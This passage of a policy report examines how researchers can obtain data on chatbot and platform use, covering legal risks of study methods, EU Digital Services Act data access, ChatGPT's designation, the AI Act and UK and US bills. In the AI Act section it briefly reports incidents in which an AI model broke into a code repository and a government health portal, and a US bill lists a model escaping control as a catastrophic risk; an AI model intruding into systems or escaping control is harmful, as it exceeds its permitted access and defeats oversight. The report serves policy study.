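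Bad actors could also pose as researchers to extract dangerous instructions. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so posing as a researcher would not protect a malicious user. This works for the promise not to sue, but less well for the promise not to close accounts, since a company that waits to see what someone does with instructions for a weapon may find out too late. Checking researchers in advance would help, and Longpre and colleagues suggest leaving that to universities or non-profits. But if the company picks only a few such partners, it is again choosing who may study it.

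A company would also have to pay staff to tell researchers from everyone else. Suppose it suspends 100,000 accounts a month, 100 of which belong to real researchers, and 2% of the other users falsely claim to be researchers when they appeal. The company would receive 1,998 false claims and at most 100 true ones, so staff would reject about 95% of the claims they read. Registering researchers beforehand would remove most of that work, but it would exclude artists and journalists who find a problem by accident. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the expense of either system is a weak reason to refuse. The risk of dangerous outputs is a better one, but it hardly applies to studies of news, elections or everyday advice.

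### Legal exposure by method

Exposure depends on the details of a study, and the table assumes a non-profit team that has not received a demand to stop.

| Method | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | Account closure; contract claims; fraud law if the test uses false documents | Account closure; contract claims; little data protection risk if no real people are involved |
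| API tests | Account closure, especially for tests of safeguards | Much the same |
| Scraping public pages while logged out | Low under computer-misuse law; uncertain if the software gets past a lock | Data protection; copyright exception for research bodies; a right to public data from very large services for some researchers |
| Scraping behind a login | Contract claims; computer-misuse law after a ban or block | The same, plus data protection |
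| Donated export files | Low; mostly ethics rules and promises to donors | Full data protection duties, including towards people mentioned in chats |
| Browser extensions | Account closure; contract claims | The same, plus data protection |
| Panels and public records | Low; limits set by the supplier or by law | Low to moderate; data protection if people are identifiable |
| Official statistics | Low; secrecy rules of the statistical office | Low; secrecy rules of the statistical office |

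An American team takes on little legal risk by collecting donated chats and more by running scripted accounts. For a European university, donated chats bring much heavier legal duties than scripted accounts do.

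## Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Researchers avoid many of these legal risks when the law requires a company to give them the data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires this of platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land (2026) counts 28 of them, including Google Search, TikTok and X. ChatGPT joined the list on August 31, 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data from designated services since October 2025, but no researcher is known to have received any.

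### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that people can already see in a service's app or on its website. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, gives a content library and an API of public posts as examples.

Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, lists examples such as what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data used to personalise recommendations, and records of moderated content. It also lists the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries a new feature on some of its users.

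The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions for each.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers at a university or other research organisation |
| Conditions | Independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, secure handling, no more data than the research needs | The same, plus a promise to publish the results free of charge |
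| Who decides | The company | A national authority |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the authority's decision |

Both rights apply only to research on systemic risks. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and mental well-being. A study of whether ChatGPT misinforms voters would qualify. Effects on wages and hiring are not on the list, so economists studying them could hardly use Article 40 to obtain usage records.

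### One application, stage by stage

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications for non-public data. They and a colleague wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams promoted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably provide, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

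Researchers apply through a portal run by the Commission. They can address the application to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country, the national authority that assesses such applications, or to the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base. For most very large services, including TikTok, the latter coordinator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The team worked at two Dutch universities and applied through the Dutch coordinator, then learned that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion and that the Irish regulator would decide under Irish law.

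The Irish regulator assessed the application against seven criteria:

1. affiliation with a research organisation;
2. independence from commercial interests;
3. disclosure of funding;
4. data security and confidentiality;
5. the need for the data and the period requested;
6. relevance to systemic risks;
7. free publication of the results.

The team applied on October 28, 2025, and received a refusal on February 19, 2026. It had failed five of the seven requirements. It had not proved that its members worked at universities, because its documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts. The regulator also found that the team had not adequately justified the data it wanted, shown that it could keep them secure, or explained what it would publish.

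Some of this was bad timing. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the regulator's guidance for applicants on February 20, the day after the refusal. But Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own approach, because they prepared the application like a grant proposal. They now advise researchers to treat it as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, though small institutions may not have those people.

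If the team had succeeded, the regulator would have sent TikTok a reasoned request, which is a formal demand for the data. The request specifies when access begins and ends and under what conditions, and the regulator publishes a summary on the portal. The company can ask for changes only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must also propose another way of giving access.

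If the regulator rejects the changes, the company can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The company can also go to court. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, which has short time limits.

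| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If every party used all the time allowed, the procedure would take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks, excluding public holidays, extensions and court cases.

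Researchers may then receive the data directly or work in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where they can analyse data without taking a copy away. The system's operator must give each researcher a separate login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project. The company must supply documentation such as codebooks, and it can't restrict the researchers' standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request allows it.

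### No approvals by September 2026

Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for social media data, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. On September 16, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a conference talk that coordinators had not yet approved any application, according to notes published in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Later reports do not mention an approval.

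For an application filed on May 19, the 80 working days ended around September 10, so the normal period had expired for all 49 by the time Weller spoke. Each application must have been refused, withdrawn, extended or left undecided past its deadline. In Germany, researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that the coordinator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. Weller said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval.

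The absence of approvals therefore does not mean that coordinators have turned down 49 projects, but without any approvals, nobody knows how companies will respond to a reasoned request. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the law firm Matheson expected in 2026 that the Irish regulator would soon issue its first reasoned request.

Researchers who want to compare services have to apply separately for each one. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and superficial, so researchers have to guess what data exist. They may ask for data that are not in a catalogue, but it is hard to show that a study needs a dataset without knowing what it contains.

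### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch applied for Google data in the week the procedure opened. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI summary. It named harm to media pluralism as the systemic risk, since news sites may close if readers stop visiting them. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that AlgorithmWatch sent the application to the German coordinator. Its earlier request, in February 2024, was about chatbots and the European Parliament elections, but it had to wait 20 months for the Commission's procedure to take effect.

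*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, September 4, 2026) states that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted-researcher access to study AI Overviews. This is very probably a mistake. AlgorithmWatch's announcements report only an application, and 12 days after the article appeared, Weller said that nobody had been approved. Google's EU base is in Ireland, so the German coordinator could not have granted access by itself. AlgorithmWatch's application was presumably one of the eight that Germany received in 2025. Researchers withdrew six of those, but PPC Land does not identify which.

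The data would be valuable because Google can count clicks for all its users, not just for a panel like Pew's. To measure the effect of the summaries themselves, AlgorithmWatch would also need the results of any A/B test in which Google withheld the summaries from a random group of users.

### Public data and the fine on X

Researchers who want public data apply directly to the company, and no coordinator vets them. This should be quicker, but it lets the company judge whether a potential critic qualifies. Weller reported that application processes differ widely, that companies do not always answer inquiries, and that they disagree about which data are public.

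If a company refuses or ignores a researcher's data request, the researcher can complain to a coordinator or the Commission. The Commission looks for patterns across complaints rather than giving an opinion on individual cases. It may then open proceedings, but these take too long to help someone studying an election next month.

The Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok that cover access to public data. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had broken the rules, because burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The Dutch team's experience fits this finding, since it requested some of TikTok's public posts through the much harder route for non-public data. The binding commitments Meta made in December 2026 concern a different problem, the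 tools users have to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (Euronews, *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 2026).

X is the only company that the Commission has fined over researchers' access. The €120 million fine, imposed on December 5, 2025, also covered the misleading design of X's blue checkmark and the poor state of its advertising archive (Mason Hayes & Curran, *The DSA Two Years On*, 2026). On access, the Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data and that its application process created unnecessary barriers.

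X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, and a ruling may take years. Zalando, an online shop that the Commission designated in April 2023, waited until September 2025 for a judgment on its challenge. If the court upholds the Commission's reasoning on scraping, very large services will find it much harder to use their terms of service against researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40(12). Researchers who scrape data would still have to comply with data protection law.

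In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, which tracks how Article 40 works, requested public data from six large platforms in the form of regular lists of their most-viewed content in each EU country. They wanted to share the lists among more than 20 research organisations, which would otherwise each have to apply.

### What counts as data

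Neither the Digital Services Act nor the procedure for accessing non-public data defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that companies exploit this gap by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. A researcher who wants to read internal guidelines or follow how a rule changed would then get nothing useful.

The Commission's examples support a broader reading, because they include individual users' engagement histories and the changelogs of moderation systems. But they appear in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law without creating duties. The examples also do not settle whether a company has to produce new data. A chatbot company stores conversations, but it may never have counted how many concern suicide or voting. It could argue that it has no access to a count that does not exist. Researchers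 can reply that the conversations exist and that they or the company could count them in a secure environment.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

According to Weller, platforms argued while the rules were being drafted that their data were too sensitive to entrust to researchers, although they regularly sell such data. Pointing to those sales is a good reply when the data are public posts, which X sells through its API, but not when they are private chats. Article 40 allows a company to disclose chats without asking the users, whereas people who donate their chat histories know that researchers will read them.

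A coordinator checks the legal basis and risk assessment that the GDPR requires of researchers. It can also consult the data protection authority before deciding, and confine the data to a secure environment. These precautions greatly reduce the risk of a leak like Cambridge Analytica, but researchers may still read about a stranger's illness or marriage. For chats, a coordinator could reasonably release counts first, and text only where researchers can't answer their question without it.

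One possible compromise is the approach in Anthropic's pilot, where a model answered questions about conversations that no researcher could read. Under Article 40, the Digital Services Coordinator would set the conditions instead of the company. Researchers would still need to see some of the text to check how often the model was wrong.

Companies have a weaker case for refusing access when they cite trade secrets. The Commission's rules treat commercial considerations as a reason to change how the company provides the data, for instance under stricter confidentiality, but not as an automatic reason to refuse access. When a company warns of harm, the coordinator has to weigh how likely and severe it is and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn, however, that secrecy may prevent anyone outside the team from checking findings based on highly sensitive data,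 which makes those findings difficult to publish in a scientific journal.

Security is a stronger objection when researchers ask how safeguards work. Someone who knew which phrases trigger a filter against weapons instructions could avoid them. But researchers rarely need that much detail. To find out whether a filter reduced dangerous replies, they need the date it was introduced and the number of dangerous replies before and after. Neither would help an attacker much.

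### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act was adopted shortly before ChatGPT's release and has no category for chatbots. The Commission therefore had to decide whether ChatGPT fits the definition of an online search engine, a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the designation that "any format" includes a written answer as well as a list of links.

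OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in October 2025 and 159.1 million by the time of the designation. Search Engine Journal confirms that the later figure also covers only search. According to PPC Land, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

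It is unclear how far the designation covers ordinary chat, in which the model answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. But they also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which suggests that private chat with a model could also fall outside the designation. The Commission similarly based WhatsApp's designation on the 51.7 million users of Channels, the app's broadcasting feature.

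A very large service must assess risks from its "related systems" as well as from the service itself, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could be one of those systems. This is plausible, because the same model writes both search answers and ordinary chat, and may switch between them within a conversation. No court has ruled on this, and until one does, researchers have a much firmer claim to data on how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources than to data on companionship, role play or delusions, which seldom involve a search.

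OpenAI could also challenge the designation. So far, the General Court has rejected challenges to designation by Zalando, Amazon and the pornography site Stripchat, and Zalando and Amazon have appealed (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). None of these companies runs a search engine, so the judgments do not settle whether a chatbot can count as one.

The European Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and given OpenAI four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, IP/26/1772). Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, wrongly gives the deadline as the end of November. PPC Land gives the end of December, which differs from the Commission's date by days at most. OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator will decide on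 applications for its non-public data.

### A request to OpenAI about an election

Suppose a French university wants to know how many people in France got wrong information from ChatGPT about how to vote in the April 2027 presidential election. Negative effects on elections are among the systemic risks listed in the Act, and ChatGPT often has to search the web to answer questions about voting, so the request stays close to the function that the Commission designated. No coordinator has ruled on a similar request, so the last column of the table is a prediction.

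| Data requested | What they would show | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Daily number of conversations in France about how to vote, with and without a web search | How many people could have been misled | Granted, unless OpenAI successfully argues that no such count exists |
| 3,000 of these conversations, no more than one per user, with names removed | How often the answers were wrong | Disputed on privacy grounds; possible in a secure environment |
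| Dates of changes to the model, the search function and the election filters | Whether a change in errors followed a change in the product | Dates granted; details of the filters withheld for security |
| Results of A/B tests of election features | Whether a safeguard worked | Disputed as a trade secret; possible under stricter confidentiality |
| Users' complete chat histories | What people believed beforehand | Refused as more than the study needs |
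| The model itself and its training data | Why it makes mistakes | Refused for the same reason |

The team needs a sample of 3,000 to estimate the error rate precisely enough. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a random sample of that size gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 3,000), or 0.5 percentage points. If OpenAI also reports two million such conversations, about 40,000 contained wrong information, give or take 10,000. Scripted accounts can't produce this estimate. The team would also need a sample of conversations that OpenAI's classifier had not selected, to find out how many questions about voting the classifier missed.

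The uncertainty about ordinary chat could badly distort the result. Say ChatGPT searches the web for 60% of these questions and gets 1% of the answers wrong, but gets 5% wrong when it answers the other 40% from memory. The overall error rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%.

If OpenAI provides only the conversations that involved a search, the researchers will find an error rate of 1% and miss about three quarters of the wrong answers (2.0 / 2.6). They should therefore request conversations with and without a search from the start, and explain that they can't assess the search function without comparing the two.

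A decision on an application filed on January 4, 2027 would be due in late April, after the first round of the election. If OpenAI contested the application at every stage, mediation could last until late August. The team could still study the election afterwards, but without any chats that users had deleted and OpenAI had erased by then.

### How little of ChatGPT is public

The same team could ask OpenAI for public data without going through a coordinator, but it would get very little because most conversations are private. The public material is mainly shared links and the custom versions of ChatGPT that users publish.

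Researchers might argue that replies are also public, since anybody can ask ChatGPT a question. If a court agreed, OpenAI would find it hard to ban qualified researchers for automated testing. But unlike a post that is already on a website, a reply does not exist until somebody asks for it. Even if the argument succeeded, it would protect audits that use scripted accounts but would not reveal what real users ask.

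Article 40(12) is more useful when people talk to a chatbot, or about one, on a public platform. Grok's replies on X are public posts on a very large service, so X's duty to give researchers access should cover them. The Commission designated Reddit on the same day as ChatGPT, and Reddit's public posts include those on its ChatGPT forum. Reddit has been charging researchers for its data. The Digital Services Act does not set a price for public data, but the Commission objected to disproportionately high fees in its 2024 preliminary findings against X. From January, researchers may be able to get more public data about ChatGPT's users from Reddit than from OpenAI.

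## Access and reporting rules in other laws

The UK and the United States have no working equivalent of Article 40. Several other laws and bills would make AI or social media companies disclose information, but most of them direct it to regulators or hired auditors.

| Law or bill | Who gets the information | What they get | From which companies | Records of real use? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
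| EU AI Act | European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, answers to questions, access to models | Providers of general-purpose models | Probably, to check compliance | Yes |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Researchers | Undecided | Services under the Online Safety Act | Possibly | The power exists, but there is no access scheme |
| US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Researchers with approved projects | Privacy-protected datasets | Social media companies | Yes, except direct messages | No |
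| California SB 53 | The public; state emergency office | Safety plans and risk reports; incidents | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models | Only incidents | Yes |
| California SB 243 | State suicide prevention office, then the public | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Operators of companion chatbots | One count | Yes; first reports due July 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Commerce Department; licensed verifiers | Incidents; unredacted records | Frontier developers, with more duties for the largest | Possibly, for verifiers | No |
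| MONITOR Act | Regulator and independent verifiers | Evidence for approving a model | Developers of advanced models | Unclear | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Models before internal or public use; incidents | Frontier developers | Unclear | No |

### The EU's AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, it can test the model through an API or examine the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so.

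The Commission could probably use these powers to get usage figures. Providers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a count of how often people misuse a model helps show whether they have done so. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so it might publish little of what it learned. An academic has no right under the Act to ask for the same figures, and the amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not add one.

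Outside studies can still affect what the Commission asks for. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a model that appears to pose a serious risk, and an audit with scripted accounts could supply the evidence. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also asks companies to give some external evaluators free access to their models after release. This access helps people who test models but doesn't let them see users' conversations. The Act may also not cover some of the subjects that outsiders study most. Stanusch and colleagues write that it does not address information-related harms, which would include misleading voters.

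Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model breaks into a computer system without causing any such result, the break-in may not count. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of code for the Ruby programming language. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

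A regulator that receives incomplete reports can estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing them with a list that outsiders have compiled. Suppose companies report 40 incidents, journalists find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The journalists' list then suggests that companies report 12 in 30, or 40%, so the total would be about

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The calculation assumes that companies are no more likely to report the incidents that journalists find than other incidents. If they mostly report incidents that are about to become public, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Outsiders can't do the calculation unless the regulator publishes enough detail to match company reports with news reports.

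### The UK's unused power

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the British government create a system for giving researchers data on online safety, but the government has not yet done so. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) lists governance, funding and technical design among the remaining decisions.

In September, a taskforce on access to social media data published a report recommending clearer guidance on scraping, a more standardised process for data donation, and a new independent body, or data intermediary, established by law. The intermediary could handle researchers' accreditation, data governance and secure access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). A team that wanted data from four companies could then deal with one body, whereas Article 40 requires it to file four applications. Boutopoulou,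 the report's lead author, says a statutory safe harbour for scraping could follow in the medium term.

The recommendations concern social media, but the government's power covers services regulated by the Online Safety Act, including some chatbots. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the act applies to chatbots that search several websites or let users share AI-generated content with one another. ChatGPT's search function fits that description. A companion app where each user talks privately to a model may not, but in February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Even a broad scheme would be limited to online safety, so it would be of little use to economists who study wages.

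### An American bill for researchers

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill before Congress, is the closest American counterpart to Article 40. The first draft dates from 2021 and the first formal bill from 2022 (Perrino, 2023, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*). Senators introduced the current version on December 1, 2025.

*Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026) describes a bill under which researchers would send proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, and social media companies would have to make the approved projects possible. Companies would also have to publish certain data continuously, including real-time information on viral content. Researchers who automatically collect public material would be safe from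 legal liability if they followed privacy rules. This protection would remove much of the risk that scrapers now face in the United States.

The bill would help less with research on chatbots because it covers social media companies. The 2023 version applied to platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users, according to MediaPost's *Senators Reintroduce Bill Requiring Platforms To Share Data With Researchers*. PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, notes that researchers could not request direct messages. Even if a court decided that a chatbot was a platform, the company could argue that a private chat with it was a direct message. Researchers would have a much better claim to Grok's public replies on X.

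The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and WTFVote's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* lists no action since. Like every other pending bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### What California makes companies report

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California requires developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report covering its capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. None of these rules requires a company to count its users or describe what they do.

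California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its emergency services office, while New York gives them 72 hours. California's law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so journalists can't obtain them that way. The office must publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027, but the lack of names will make it hard for outsiders to match those incidents to ones they already know about.

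SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, comes closer to measuring everyday use. From July 1, 2027, operators must report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, along with their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data on its website. The law excludes bots used only for tasks such as customer service. It is less clear whether a general chatbot like ChatGPT counts as a companion, so some of the largest companies may decide they have nothing to report.

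### The federal proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The paper does not mention a right for independent researchers to see usage data under any of the three.

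Of the three, only the FRONTIER Act has a detailed summary that shows who would see a company's records. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) covers the July version of the bill, which has since been revised. The top tier consists of developers with revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. The verifier would therefore have a good case for seeing conversation logs, as long as they were relevant to catastrophic risk.

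The July bill defines such a risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It covers only certain causes, such as help with a weapon or a model's escape from control. If a chatbot gave dangerous dosage advice to 500 people in separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold, and such advice is not a listed cause. Laws already passed have the same emphasis. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making companies write and publish safety frameworks, and these contain little about ordinary use.

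States could still fill the gap. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped them from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the current proposals overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. A state could therefore copy California's count of crisis referrals or require similar counts. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so it would be slow to produce any information.

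Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have required companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft's rules on frontier models, but its July summary doesn't include this requirement. A Senate draft from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office has a title on AI's effects on jobs, which includes required disclosures, additions to existing surveys, and Labor Department reports.

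A count of layoffs would miss most of the decline in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young American workers, because it came mainly from reduced hiring. The count would also depend on employers' explanations, and a firm may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The additions to existing surveys are more promising because a statistical office could ask every firm the same questions about AI use and hiring, including firms that dismissed nobody.

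### Regulators, auditors and researchers

Regulators and auditors can answer some questions about usage data better than independent researchers can. A regulator with the right powers could order OpenAI to reveal the error rates of the classifier behind its figure for role play. An auditor inside the company could read a random sample of conversations and measure the rates again. Neither would normally study whether people who role-play with a chatbot become lonelier, because the answer has no bearing on compliance. Researchers would, but they would need data on individual users over time and a survey of how those users felt.

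Independent researchers are also free to publish results that nobody commissioned, and other teams can try to repeat them, while auditors usually work under confidentiality agreements. The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a redacted report of a yearly compliance audit.

Companies also choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The July bill is meant to limit this by having the government license verifiers and by requiring a yearly report to Congress on their independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal for private assessors, argues that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every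 release. Paid auditing is likely to spread before Congress decides, because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Who chooses the metric

A company that has to report a number often chooses how to measure it. SB 243 requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't specify which detector to use or how sensitive to make it. An operator can also lower an alarming count by making its chatbot refer fewer people to crisis services, which would leave users worse off.

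Outsiders could catch this with scripted accounts. Suppose an operator reports 90,000 referrals one year and 60,000 the next. In the first year, auditors send the chatbot messages that express suicidal thoughts and get a referral 90% of the time. In the second year they get one 60% of the time. If their messages resemble real ones and the chatbot seldom refers anyone by mistake, the number of real messages that called for a referral was

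first year: 90,000 / 0.9 = 100,000

second year: 60,000 / 0.6 = 100,000.

The number of such messages stayed the same, so a change in the chatbot's behaviour caused the whole fall in referrals. Establishing this takes both sources, because the operator's count leaves out people the chatbot missed and the audit does not measure how many people needed help. If a tenth of the second year's referrals were mistakes, for instance because the user was writing a novel, the estimate for that year would drop to 54,000 / 0.6, or 90,000. Donated chats could help check both assumptions, since they contain real wording and show some of the mistaken referrals.

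So even a poorly defined total is useful if the company counts the same way each year or says when it has changed its method. Outside researchers also lack the totals they need to weight a sample of donors. Suppose a company reported two referrals per 10,000 conversations, and donated histories contained five per 10,000. Researchers would then know that the donors' chats over-represent such conversations by a factor of 2.5, and could give those conversations less weight. They could not assume that the same factor applies to role play or homework.

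SB 243 doesn't allow even that calculation, because operators have to report the number of referrals but not the number of conversations or users. The count also doesn't distinguish one person who receives 50 referrals from 50 people who receive one each. Requiring operators to report the number of conversations and the number of different users referred as well would fix both problems without disclosing any chats.
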